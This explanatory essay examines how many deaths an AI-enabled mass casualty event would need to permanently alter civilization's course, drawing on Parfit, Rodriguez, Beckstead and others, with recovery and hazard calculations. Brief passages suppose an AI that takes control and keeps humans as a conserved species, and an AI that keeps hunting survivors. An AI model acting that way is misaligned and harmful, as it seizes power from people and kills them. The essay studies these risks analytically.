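# How large an AI-enabled mass casualty event would have to be to change civilization's course permanently

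## What counts as a permanent change of course

An AI-enabled mass casualty event is an event, or a connected chain of events, that kills many people and that an AI system made possible, more likely or deadlier. The definition covers both misuse by people and AI systems acting on their own, with death tolls from dozens to billions. Researchers disagree about how large such an event would have to be to permanently change civilization's course. Some would say a few hundred million deaths, some would say nearly everyone alive, and some think size is the wrong measure.

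The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how well survivors would cope, and partly about what "course" and "permanently" mean. The usual word for the course is "trajectory", which *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) defines as the path civilization takes over the whole future in which it could exist. *Trajectory change*, on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), quotes a looser description of a trajectory as a collection of graphs showing how rich people are, what technologies they have, how happy they are, and so on.

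A death toll shows up as a sudden drop in only one of those graphs, and two events with the same toll can leave very different worlds. A pandemic leaves infrastructure standing, as Baum and colleagues point out, while a nuclear war destroys cities and may block the sunlight that crops need. The survivors' location also matters, since small groups in distant bunkers may contribute little to later generations. Some permanent changes need no deaths, such as a world dictatorship that nobody can remove. Lawmakers and AI companies write their harm thresholds largely in terms of deaths and damage, but for purposes that have little to do with civilization's long-term course.

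### Four outcomes

After a large mass casualty event, civilization could end up in any of four positions. The mildest is full recovery, in which population, technology, institutions and values return within a few generations to where they would have been without the event. The deaths are still permanent, and the people born later are different individuals from those who would otherwise have lived.

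A civilization that recovers after a delay passes through the same stages, only later. Whether the delay matters in the very long run depends on how civilization grows. Baum and colleagues compare a civilization that grows as 2^t with one that runs n years behind, at 2^(t−n). The delayed civilization catches up if growth eventually reaches a fixed ceiling, but not if growth never stops or stops at a fixed date.

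In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how much value a delay would lose. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the effect of an event is the area between the old curve and the new one. A delay of d years shifts the curve d years to the right. If something external fixes humanity's end date, such as the Sun burning out, the delay reduces the total value by about d × (v_end − v_now), where v_now is the value of a year at today's level and v_end is the value of a year at the final level, because humanity spends d more years at today's level and d fewer at the final one. The loss is the same whether the future lasts a million years or a billion, unless a longer future reaches a higher final level. If humanity's own technology brings about the end, the delay postpones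 the end too, so no value is lost and humanity gains d years at today's level.

These results hold for small shifts that move every strand of progress together, and a catastrophe that killed billions would be unlikely to cause such a small, uniform shift. Still, they give a reason to count a pure delay as recovery, since civilization eventually reaches the same point. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, takes a stricter view and includes delays among the catastrophes that affect the far future.

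A third possibility is a lasting difference that is neither clearly better nor clearly worse. *Past and future trajectory changes*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives the Islamic prohibition of alcohol as a historical example. The rule has lasted, and its effect is visible on a map of alcohol consumption today. The borders of the Islamic world might have been different if the battles of Tours or Talas had gone the other way, though this is conjecture, as such claims nearly always are. The essay leaves open whether less drinking is a gain or a loss, at least for the modern world. The example shows that a change can be permanent for practical purposes without being a catastrophe.

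The worst outcome is permanent loss, in which civilization ends or stays on a lower path forever. Both permanent loss and the lasting neutral difference are permanent trajectory changes.

### The path nobody sees

An event changes civilization's course permanently if the gap never closes between the future that follows it and the future the same world would have had without it. The comparison is with that alternative future, rather than with the world on the day before the event, because the world was already changing. Baum and colleagues doubt that anything like the present state of civilization can last into the distant future; they expect it to end or to transform itself. A world that returned to its 2026 condition by 2126 might still be a century behind where it would have been without the event.

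*Past and future trajectory changes* requires a trajectory change to be long-lasting, avoidable and morally significant. Avoidability is hard to establish because we can't observe what would have happened without the event. For past events, historians can only look for comparable societies that escaped the change. For example, genetic evidence shows that Indian castes have married within their own groups for thousands of years, so the caste system clearly lasted. To argue that it was avoidable, the essay points to Persia, Greece and Rome, where related invaders seem to have set up weaker systems with no modern counterpart to Indian caste. It then concedes that something in ancient Indian politics may have made the persistence of caste almost inevitable. Three loosely similar societies are weak evidence of what could have happened in India, and a worldwide catastrophe would leave no unaffected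 societies for comparison.

For a future event, the course the world would have taken without it has to be forecast, and forecasts differ. United Nations projections put the world's population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), and Joseph Chamie, a former director of the UN Population Division, gives a projected figure of 10.3 billion for 2084. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July 2026 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. The two official figures for the current population differ by roughly 100 million, which is more than the number of people who would die in an event that killed 1 percent of humanity.

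People living after the event might not know either. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and uses advanced AI to make itself irremovable. Only its inner circle knows it cannot be removed, so everyone else reasonably keeps hoping for liberation. This is a case of lock-in, a state of power, institutions or values that has become practically impossible to reverse. People could also make the opposite mistake, because a regime that looks permanent may turn out to be short-lived. Arguments about thresholds therefore have to use probabilities, above all the non-recovery probability, which is the chance that civilization never recovers if a catastrophe of a stated size happens.

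### A ladder of sizes

Fixed shares of today's population are useful reference points for the size of an event. The base here is 8.30 billion people, from the UN's 2024 population projections.

The simplest sum about recovery asks how long a population takes to regain its old size. Call the old size N. If a share f dies, (1 − f)N people remain. If they then grow at a steady rate g, their number after t years is (1 − f)N·e^(gt). Setting this equal to N and solving for t gives

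t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / g.

A population growing 1 percent a year recovers from a 10 percent loss in about 11 years, a 50 percent loss in 69 and a 90 percent loss in 230.

| Size of event | Deaths | Survivors | Time to regain old headcount at 1 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands (here 5,000) | 5,000 | 8.30 billion | half an hour |
| COVID-19 scale (about a quarter of 1 percent) | roughly 20 million | 8.28 billion | 3 months |
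| 1 percent | 83 million | 8.22 billion | 1 year |
| 10 percent | 830 million | 7.47 billion | 11 years |
| 50 percent | 4.15 billion | 4.15 billion | 69 years |
| 99.99 percent | all but 830,000 | 830,000 | about 920 years |
| Extinction | 8.30 billion | none | never |

Because recovery time grows logarithmically, each further tenfold cut in the number of survivors adds the same 230 years. An event that left one person in ten thousand would set the population back by less than a thousand years, which is very little on the timescales that Ord or Baum and colleagues consider. Only extinction would make the population loss permanent. Someone who considered population alone would conclude that nothing short of extinction, or something close to it, could matter in the long run.

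The calculation depends heavily on steady growth, which the world is not heading for. Statistics Times gives the UN's expected rate as 0.83 percent for 2026 and 0.5 percent by 2046, with the population shrinking by 2084. In more than half of all countries and areas, women already have fewer than the 2.1 children on average that keep a population constant, according to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024). Halving the growth rate doubles every regrowth time in the table. If the survivors' numbers followed the growth rates that the UN now projects, they would rise by about 24 percent (the ratio of 10.3 to 8.3 billion) and then fall, so a loss of more than about 19 percent would never be fully made up. Survivors might have more or fewer children than the projections assume. Regrowth depends on how people choose to live afterwards, which the formula takes as given.

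A population can also regain its old size without returning to its old path. If it halves and then grows exactly as fast as it would have anyway, it will be half the size it would have been at every later date, and the 69 years in the table are the length of the delay. The gap closes only if the survivors grow faster than the undisturbed population would have, or if the undisturbed population would have leveled off, allowing them to catch up.

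A larger omission is that the formula measures only population size. A population could pass its old size under different rulers, with different beliefs and without most of its science, and still count as fully recovered. Baum and colleagues collect estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself, ranging from 150 to 40,000, so the 830,000 survivors of a 99.99 percent loss could be enough to continue the species if they were not too scattered. Rebuilding industry could be harder. It arose independently only once, in Britain, and the cheapest fossil fuels and metal ores have since been used up, although ruined cities would hold plenty of smelted metal. In a deliberately rough sketch, Baum and colleagues suggest that survivors who lost farming would probably redevelop it, while those who lost industry would have about an even chance of regaining it. They drew the farming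 curve by hand to stress how tentative it was.

### Existential catastrophe and the classes of trajectory

The best-known term for the worst outcomes is existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adopts, covers any event that ends intelligent life from Earth too early, or that causes the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop well. This can happen without human extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value and keeps *Homo sapiens* alive as a conserved species, as people have done with giant pandas. Greaves includes a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller humanity lives at subsistence level and never regains advanced technology. The related term global catastrophic risk is vaguer still, and *Extinction of the human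 species*, a review of the field, notes that it has no single crisp definition.

Greaves considers two ways to interpret "permanent" and "drastic". The first counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it actually destroys a large fraction of the future's value. The second counts it if it destroys a large fraction of the future's *expected* value, which is the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. She suggests that "large" could reasonably mean 50 or 90 percent. The choice between the two tests matters for events well short of extinction. If a catastrophe carries a 10 percent chance that civilization never recovers, and we assume for simplicity that the future loses all its value without recovery and none with it, then the catastrophe destroys a tenth of the future's expected value. That is an enormous loss, but too small a fraction to meet the expected-value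 test. The same event meets the actual-value test in the 10 percent of cases where civilization never recovers, though nobody can tell at the time which cases those are.

A change can also be permanent without being drastic. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century but make civilization 5 percent less valuable at all later times. Forming this government would not cause an existential catastrophe, but it would lose about five times as much expected value as it saved. If a mass casualty event frightened governments into forming it, their response would cause the permanent damage.

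Baum and colleagues sort the whole range of futures into four classes:

- status quo trajectories, in which civilization carries on in broadly its present state;
- catastrophe trajectories, in which one or more events do it significant harm;
- technological transformation trajectories, in which a breakthrough, for instance in AI or biotechnology, puts it on a fundamentally different course;
- astronomical trajectories, in which it spreads beyond Earth.

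The paper further divides the catastrophe class into extinction, survival without farming or industry, and survival with farming but without industry. Survivors may stay at that reduced level, recover, or suffer a second disaster while they are weak. According to the paper, catastrophes of a given severity would probably have much the same aftermath whether or not an advanced technology caused them, which is a reason to think that past plagues and wars hold lessons for AI-enabled events. The exception is futures worse than extinction, such as mass enslavement by whoever or whatever controls the technology.

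Choosing which measure of civilization's course to track is partly an ethical decision. Someone who values total wellbeing will care about population for its own sake, someone who values average wellbeing will care about it less, and someone who gives priority to the worst-off will look at inequality. So two people could agree on every fact about an event's aftermath and still disagree about whether it was a loss.

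On one view, only an event that brought humanity close to extinction would change the long run, because any larger group of survivors would probably rebuild. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has studied the prospect of rebuilding at length and discusses it in 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. On another view, hundreds of millions of deaths could be enough, because a shock of that size might start a collapse, and Baum and colleagues warn that recovery from one is not guaranteed. On a third, the death toll matters less than who holds power when the event strikes and which decisions are about to become irreversible, because a temporary advantage gained just before a lock-in could, as *Beyond Existential Risk* argues, last indefinitely.

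## The view that only near-extinction changes the long run

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave this view its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare three outcomes, from best to worst: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the bigger gap between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he believed the gap between the two wars was much bigger. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* quotes his warning that destroying mankind would be "much worse than most people think".

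He seems to have been right about most people. In a survey that the British Psychological Society describes, researchers gave 1,251 members of the British public five variations on the comparison. In one, which used 80 percent instead of 99, fewer than a quarter of people said the gap between 80 and 100 percent was the greater one.

The majority view is reasonable if only the number of deaths matters. With today's population, going from peace to 99 percent dead kills 8.2 billion people, and going from 99 to 100 percent kills another 83 million. Parfit's ranking depends on what happens afterwards. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's summary of his argument, the survivors of a war that killed 99 percent could rebuild civilization and probably would, while a war that killed everyone would leave no descendants and end science and art.

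The argument depends on how likely recovery is, which "probably" leaves open. Suppose the future is worth V, an amount so large that the deaths themselves add very little to the loss. (Many people reject that assumption, and they can still hold the majority view.) Let p be the probability that civilization never recovers from the war that kills 99 percent. The expected loss is then pV for the first step and (1 − p)V for the last, so Parfit's ranking holds whenever p is below one half. The claim that *only* near-extinction changes the long run is much stronger, because it requires p to be close to zero. At p = 0.1, the expected loss from the last step is nine times that from the first, but the first is still a tenth of V.

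Luisa Rodriguez's two studies make the most detailed case that p is close to zero. According to 80,000 Hours, she may have spent more time on this question than anyone else.

### Would the survivors die out?

In her first study, Rodriguez asks whether a collapse of civilization would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She counts it as a collapse if nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government stop working at the same time for more than six months. She considers three hypothetical catastrophes, each starting from a population rounded to 8 billion, and rates the chance of extinction in words rather than numbers.

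| Share killed | Damage assumed | Left alive at first | Likely to get through the following years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | None to infrastructure or climate, as in a pandemic | 4 billion | Millions to hundreds of millions, if civilization collapses at all | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 percent | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
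| 99.99 percent | The same, from a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 800,000 | Probably tens of thousands after some decades | Fairly unlikely |

In the pandemic case she doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere, and most of the experts she interviewed agreed, though how well food and power supplies would cope is disputed. If it did collapse everywhere, the leftover goods would keep billions of people alive for several months to a year. She expects people to fight over them until the number alive roughly matched the supplies. The survivors would then have what Lewis Dartnell, author of the rebuilding manual *The Knowledge*, calls a grace period, a year to a decade in which they could live off shops, grain stores and pharmacies while they learned to farm, hunt and fish. Many would already know how to farm, since between 1 and 2 billion people live by subsistence farming today.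 If a tenth of the subsistence farmers still alive could carry on, they alone would number more than 50 million.

Rodriguez considers one discouraging historical parallel, the Franklin expedition. Its hundred-odd men died in an Arctic where the Inuit had lived for millennia, because they lacked the local hunting techniques. She searched a best-selling survival handbook for the facts that would have saved such expeditions and found nearly all of them. But someone who has read how to find a seal's breathing hole in the ice may still fail to find one, and she says her biggest uncertainty here is how hard it would be to survive on basic knowledge.

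Nuclear winter makes the food problem much worse, but some regions suffer less than others. In the climate models she cites, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Farming could continue in Australia and New Zealand, and possibly in South America and central Africa, and the cold would last ten years at most. A 1983 study estimated that a war using 10,000 megatons would leave lethal fallout over about 30 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. She puts the American and Russian arsenals at roughly 2,500 megatons, which reduces the estimate to 7.5 percent. That area could still contain an enormous number of people, but most of the land would remain habitable.

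With 800,000 people left, stored goods would spoil long before the survivors could eat them all. The new danger is that survivors end up in groups too small to last. She puts the minimum viable population, the smallest with enough genetic diversity to survive, at 100 to 1,000. Her main example is today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population still grew quickly. If the survivors lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the land, she estimates, a band would have to cross an area the size of Oxfordshire to meet another, and roads, rivers and abandoned cities would bring people together faster than chance would.

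Her figure is near the low end of the 150 to 40,000 range that Baum and colleagues collected. If 40,000 were right, one survivor in twenty would have to join a single interbreeding population, which would be hard without working transport. A group below the minimum could still survive, though with a higher risk of inherited illness, and other groups may find it in time.

The study's most persuasive argument is a simple calculation. If there are n separate groups and each has a chance q of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is q^n. If the 800,000 survivors are split into 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 it is 45 percent, but this assumes that a town of 10,000 people would almost always die to the last person. If each group's chance of dying out is 90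 percent, the highest that Rodriguez finds credible for groups of that size, the chance of losing all 80 drops to about 1 in 5,000.

All of this assumes that the groups fail independently. If there is also a chance c of some event that reaches every group, the chance that they all fail becomes c + (1 − c)q^n, which can never fall below c however many groups there are. Droughts, contaminated wells and local epidemics strike groups separately, but a worldwide cooling would affect them all, as she acknowledges. One commenter on the study thought most of the extinction risk from war lay in a future with far larger arsenals, including automated weapons that keep killing survivors. An AI system that kept pursuing people after the initial attack would also be a common cause of failure, and scattering would protect people from it much less than from a drought.

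Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once only 80,000 to 8,000 people remain, a loss of 99.999 to 99.9999 percent, even without damage to infrastructure or climate. The evidence for this estimate is thin. She calls the study a first step and reports spending 5 to 10 hours researching survival without food, water and power systems, and an hour or two on several of the other questions. She relied on popular books, expert interviews and some speculation.

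### Would they rebuild?

Civilization's course would also change permanently if a few million people survived but farmed by hand forever. In a second study, Rodriguez therefore assumes that people survive and asks whether industry would return. She deliberately starts from a bad case in which the survivors have also lost farming and live by hunting and gathering.

Farming looks easy to get back. It arose independently in several regions within about 5,000 years, not long after the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago. The leading explanation is that farming was not possible without a stable, mild climate. She expects it to return within years wherever the climate allows.

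Industry is harder to judge. The fact that it arose only once is limited evidence that it was unlikely, because eighteenth-century trade spread British methods around the world before anyone else had time to invent their own. Some historians think Rome and Song dynasty China came close. Rome had growing coal production, long-distance trade and property rights. China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery before its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. On one account, a growing market is enough to start an industrial revolution, so Rome and China were unlucky not to have one. Others think abundant natural resources were essential, and some add high wages, cheap energy and a culture that rewarded invention, a combination that may be very rare.

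To quantify this disagreement, Rodriguez models the wait from farming to industry with an exponential distribution, which assumes that industrialization has the same chance of happening every year. Her best guess is an average wait of 10,000 years, close to what actually happened. Her pessimistic estimate is 90,000 years, which assumes that Britain would have industrialized as early as it did in only one history out of ten.

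The survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, and she estimates how much each would speed things up.

| What survivors inherit | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, minus depleted natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, from basic medicine and farming knowledge | 1.1 to 3 times |
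| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Surviving goods matter partly as tools and partly as examples to copy. Craftsmen took two or three centuries to perfect the precision metal screw, but survivors could find one and copy it. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. Dry air can preserve books for centuries, and she counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

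Some of her own examples suggest the opposite. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for well over a thousand years before anyone made comparable concrete again, in 1824. Islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. Small populations are especially prone to losing skills, because most pupils turn out worse than their teacher and only a large group reliably produces a few who are better.

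Multiplying the low ends of the table gives about 2.7 and multiplying the high ends gives 90, so she reports that recovery would be 3 to 90 times faster than the first time. Dividing the waiting times by these numbers gives her main results, a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic estimate of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the speed of the estimated recovery comes from the row for institutions and values, which she describes as very speculative. Without that row, the combined multiplier ranges from about 0.5 to 9, the best guess becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years, and the pessimistic estimate becomes 10,000 to 165,000 years. So a large part of the case for quick recovery is an assumption that the survivors' great-grandchildren would still value property rights, honest government and the scientific method.

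Population growth is a smaller worry. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and the host, Rob Wiblin, calculated that a population cut by 99.9 percent and growing at a hunter-gatherer rate of 0.1 percent a year would return to its old size in 7,000 years. They were also not very worried about low birth rates, because even if most people wanted two children or fewer, groups that wanted more would eventually make up most of the population.

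### The hazard calculation

Slow recovery matters because something else might kill everyone in the meantime. If the chance of extinction in any one year is h, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T, which for small h is almost exactly exp(−hT). Rodriguez sets h at 1 in 870,000, an upper estimate of the yearly risk from natural causes that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) derived from the long survival of the genus *Homo*. The chance of recovering in time is then exp(−T/870,000), which is 99.99 percent for a recovery taking 100 years and 96.3 percent (she reports 97) for one taking 33,000 years. She therefore concludes that humanity would regain technological civilization with a probability between 97 and 99.99 percent.

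The result is very sensitive to h. The middle column below uses 1 in 14,000, a looser limit that the same three researchers derived from the survival of *Homo sapiens* alone. They thought the true natural risk was almost certainly lower. The last column assumes 1 in 10,000, or about 1 percent a century.

| Years to recover | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
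| 100 | 99.99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 93% | 90% |
| 3,700 | 99.6% | 77% | 69% |
| 33,000 | 96% | 9% | 4% |

A 90 percent chance of success requires a yearly hazard below about 1 in 35,000 if recovery takes 3,700 years, and below about 1 in 313,000 if it takes 33,000 years. For a 33,000-year recovery at a yearly hazard of 1 in 14,000, the draft prints a 32 percent chance of success, but the formula gives 9 percent.

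Nobody has measured the hazard that a fallen civilization would face, and 1 in 10,000 is only a test value. There are reasons to expect the hazard to exceed the natural rate. Leftover weapons might still work, the climate might be hostile, and the survival record of *Homo* comes from people who learned to live off the land from childhood. Seth Baum has made a related criticism of the 1-in-870,000 figure, which *Extinction of the human species* reports. He says the figure leaves out how natural threats would interact with the fragilities of modern civilization. On the other hand, scattered farmers couldn't build most of the technologies that make the present century dangerous, though that protection would fade as they neared industrialization again.

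The 4 percent in the bottom corner is also too low, because it assumes that recovery takes exactly 33,000 years. If industry instead has the same chance of returning every year, as in Rodriguez's model, and 33,000 years is only the average wait, some civilizations would recover much earlier, and the chance of success rises to 1/(1 + 33,000/10,000), or about 23 percent.

A more serious problem is that the formula counts only extinction as failure, on the assumption that any civilization that lasts long enough will industrialize. It leaves out societies that survive for a million years without ever escaping subsistence farming. If such an outcome had a 10 percent chance, the chance of recovery could not exceed 90 percent, however small h was.

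Rodriguez has moved in that direction herself. She wrote the draft between October 2019 and April 2020 and posted it more than two years later with a warning that parts of it were "likely to be substantially wrong". She also said she now thought technological stagnation somewhat likelier than when she wrote it, mainly because of the risk of extreme and long-lasting climate change. *Civilisation resilience*, an undated 80,000 Hours profile, gives her estimate of the chance of eventual recovery after a nuclear disaster that kills 90 to 99.99 percent of people as roughly 90 to 97 percent. The lower figure implies a 10 percent chance of no recovery, which is hard to call close to zero.

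### Fuel, heat, a second disaster and changed values

Rodriguez answers the common doubt that industry could return without the cheapest fossil fuels by arguing that plenty of coal remains near the surface. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double what all of Britain produced in 1850, and it is an open pit that survivors could reach without advanced technology. They could also bake wood into charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and is renewable, although it takes a great deal of forest. Rodriguez draws heavily on a book by Dartnell, who thinks that survivors could rebuild, although she lists him among those who think that losing half the population or less would probably cause collapse. Dartnell also supervised both studies, so the two are not independent sources.

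This seems enough to show that fuel wouldn't run out on the first attempt, but not that it would be cheap. A commenter on the second study thought that expensive energy might do more than delay recovery. If output never grew faster than population, each gain would go into feeding more people, and the economy would stay at subsistence level. Rodriguez takes such traps seriously for farming but expects books and surviving examples to get people out of them. She is less confident about recovery if civilization collapsed many times and used up more of the accessible fuel on each attempt.

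Relying on coal also makes the climate problem worse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that burning two or three times as much coal as humanity already has would put a rebuilding society in deep trouble, especially if it couldn't yet make modern solar panels or reactors. Rodriguez agreed that this was one of the most plausible routes to stagnation. The philosopher William MacAskill, who advised on her project, and the researcher John Halstead have worked out a scenario in which the warming begins before the collapse. Rival powers burn fossil fuels in an arms race and abandon their climate agreements, then a war destroys the technology that could have removed the carbon. The world keeps warming after the war, and in most regions people and livestock can't cope without air conditioning and some crops fail. A nuclear winter ends within a decade, but by Rodriguez's account severe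 warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than any of her recovery times. People could move toward the poles, and *Extinction of the human species* notes that both MacAskill and Ord consider the direct extinction risk from climate change very low. But a low extinction risk doesn't rule out stagnation, since people can survive in a climate that keeps them poor.

A second disaster could also strike while civilization was weak. According to the same review, a world recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid, but total extinction is still "a very high bar", even for several threats together. At 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of a natural extinction in the ten years after a collapse is about 1 in 87,000. A human-caused disaster is more likely to follow a collapse, because a war that causes one also leaves enemies, grievances and unused weapons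 behind. Another commenter on the first study argued that groups might regain the use of weapons of mass destruction before they regained treaties or stable governments. In the interview, Rodriguez was more concerned about a long cycle of recovery and collapse. If each recovery had a 95 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 60 percent.

Survivors who had watched technology kill nearly everyone might also decide to do without it. Rodriguez doesn't think this would last, since every group on Earth would have to agree and keep agreeing for centuries, and any group that returned to technology would gain an advantage. Japan limited its use of foreign technology for generations, then modernized quickly when it saw other countries' warships. Her argument is strong against a permanent rejection of technology, because a single group that broke the agreement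 would be enough to restart progress.

This argument is much weaker for values in general. Competition may favor societies that build engines, but there is no obvious reason it should favor fair or humane ones. Rodriguez acknowledges that she may have too much faith in the continuity of culture and institutions. One commenter on the first study worried less about extinction than about a recovery that ended in dystopia, and mentioned that the philosopher Nick Beckstead held similar views. A commenter on the second study put the loss of humanity's long-term potential from such catastrophes at around 10 percent, partly because survivors might recover their technology with worse values and then lock those values into AI.

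## The view that hundreds of millions of deaths could be enough

A recovery that ends with worse values could also follow a much smaller disaster than the ones Rodriguez studied. Nick Beckstead made this case in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015), while working at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defines a level 1 event as a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, such as an extreme pandemic, and a level 2 event as one that wipes out humanity. He avoids the usual terms because they would prejudge his question, which is whether a level 1 event can be an existential catastrophe.

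He accepts that the very long-term future matters more than anything else, so he disagrees with the near-extinction view only about recovery. He associated that view with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and took it to mean working almost entirely on level 2 events. He argued for a "dual focus" because he thought level 1 events, in total, threatened the future about as much as level 2 events.

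His first premise is that large catastrophes are much more likely than extinction. A pandemic can kill a tenth of humanity without reaching every island and bunker. He thinks the same holds for nuclear war, climate change and geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate), and that most of his opponents would agree.

He then argues that modern progress is recent and poorly understood. The last few centuries brought a huge rise in income per person, the abolition of slavery, democracy and women's equality, changes with no parallel in earlier history. When he asked historians whether this progress had to happen, they disagreed. David Christian thought that some very general features of industrialization, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable for a species that passes on a lot of knowledge. Joel Mokyr thought that industry depended on an unusual scientific culture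 in Europe, and that without it nobody would have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

Finally, he says a level 1 event has essentially no precedent since this progress began. The Black Death came before it. By his figures, the 1918 flu killed 3 to 5 percent of the world's population and the Second World War killed 2 to 4 percent. He concludes that civilization might not fully recover from a level 1 event, though he guesses that recovery is "significantly more likely than not".

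Beckstead's claim about precedent is weaker for the smallest level 1 events than for events that kill much more than 5 percent of the population. Three to 5 percent of today's population is 250 to 415 million people, and past events have killed that share of the world's population without stopping progress.

### A break-even rule

Beckstead gives no probabilities, but his argument implies a simple rule. Let L be the probability of a large catastrophe short of extinction, E the probability of an extinction event, and r the non-recovery probability after the large catastrophe. If the future is worth V and non-recovery loses all of it, the expected losses are L × r × V and E × V. They are equal when

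r = E / L.

Suppose the chance of a large catastrophe this century is 5 percent and the chance of an extinction event is 0.1 percent. The two classes then matter equally if r is 2 percent. If r is higher, large catastrophes matter more.

Real forecasts give very different answers. In a 2022 tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. That includes extinction, so the table subtracts the extinction figure from the catastrophe figure. The result is only approximate because both figures are medians.

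| Source of the inputs | Large catastrophe (L) | Extinction (E) | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Same, extinction ten times less likely | 5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Same, extinction ten times likelier | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 8% | 1% | 13% |
| Experts, all causes | 14% | 6% | 43% |
| Superforecasters, biological causes only | 1.8% | 0.01 to 0.02% | about 1% |

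Even the superforecasters' figures would require a 13 percent probability of non-recovery for all causes together, which is higher than Rodriguez's estimates for far deadlier events. For pandemics alone, a probability of 1 percent would be enough. Beckstead's argument is therefore much stronger for some hazards than for others.

The rule also treats all large catastrophes alike. Level 1 has no upper limit short of extinction, so it includes events that kill billions, and r is an average over the whole range. The invented figures below divide the 5 percent into three bands.

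| Deaths | Probability | Non-recovery probability | Expected share of the future lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion | 4% | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| 1 to 4 billion | 0.9% | 7% | 0.063% |
| More than 4 billion | 0.1% | 33% | 0.033% |

The losses for the class as a whole add up to 0.1 percent, the same as the loss from extinction events in the first example. But events that kill hundreds of millions make up four-fifths of the probability and only 4 percent of the loss. Someone could accept the dual focus and still think a permanent trajectory change would require billions of deaths. To show that hundreds of millions could be enough, Beckstead needs mechanisms by which events of that size would cause such a change.

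### How progress could stall

The first mechanism is the loss of scientific skill. Beckstead supposes that science depends on supporting institutions and on tacit knowledge, which students absorb by working alongside experts. If a catastrophe hit hardest in the fairly few places with strong innovative science, progress might stall for decades or scientific culture might disappear. In a comment on the essay, reposted to the EA Forum, Jim Terry thought it likely that any level 1 event would hit some groups much harder than others, for instance if a disease spread fully only in big cities.

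This mechanism depends on where people die. If 5 percent of scientists died, spread evenly across countries and fields, 95 percent would be left to teach the next generation. Mokyr's argument also gives this view little support, because a scientific culture might be very unlikely to arise and still be hard to destroy once many countries have it.

A stall would also leave more time for something else to go wrong. Beckstead points out that society can stop inventing while it keeps using and spreading the weapons it already has. At Rodriguez's natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, a 50-year stall adds a risk of less than 0.01 percent. For the added risk to reach 2 percent, the yearly hazard would have to be about 0.04 percent, mostly from human activity. A stall might also delay new weapons, which would reduce the hazard. Beckstead adds that civilization could use up its fossil fuels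 before finding substitutes, or never regain the science needed to settle space.

A catastrophe could also shift power toward authoritarian states if it hit open societies harder. Beckstead imagines that an authoritarian regime with the influence the United States had in 2015 might suppress science, or use advanced technology to make its rule permanent, which would be a lock-in. A commenter on the EA Forum essay *Irrecoverable collapse* argued that a catastrophe could push the world toward totalitarianism without any collapse, as some people think a different outcome of the Second World War might have. The essayist could imagine authoritarian rule in particular countries but found it hard to see how a pandemic or nuclear war would lead to a totalitarian world government.

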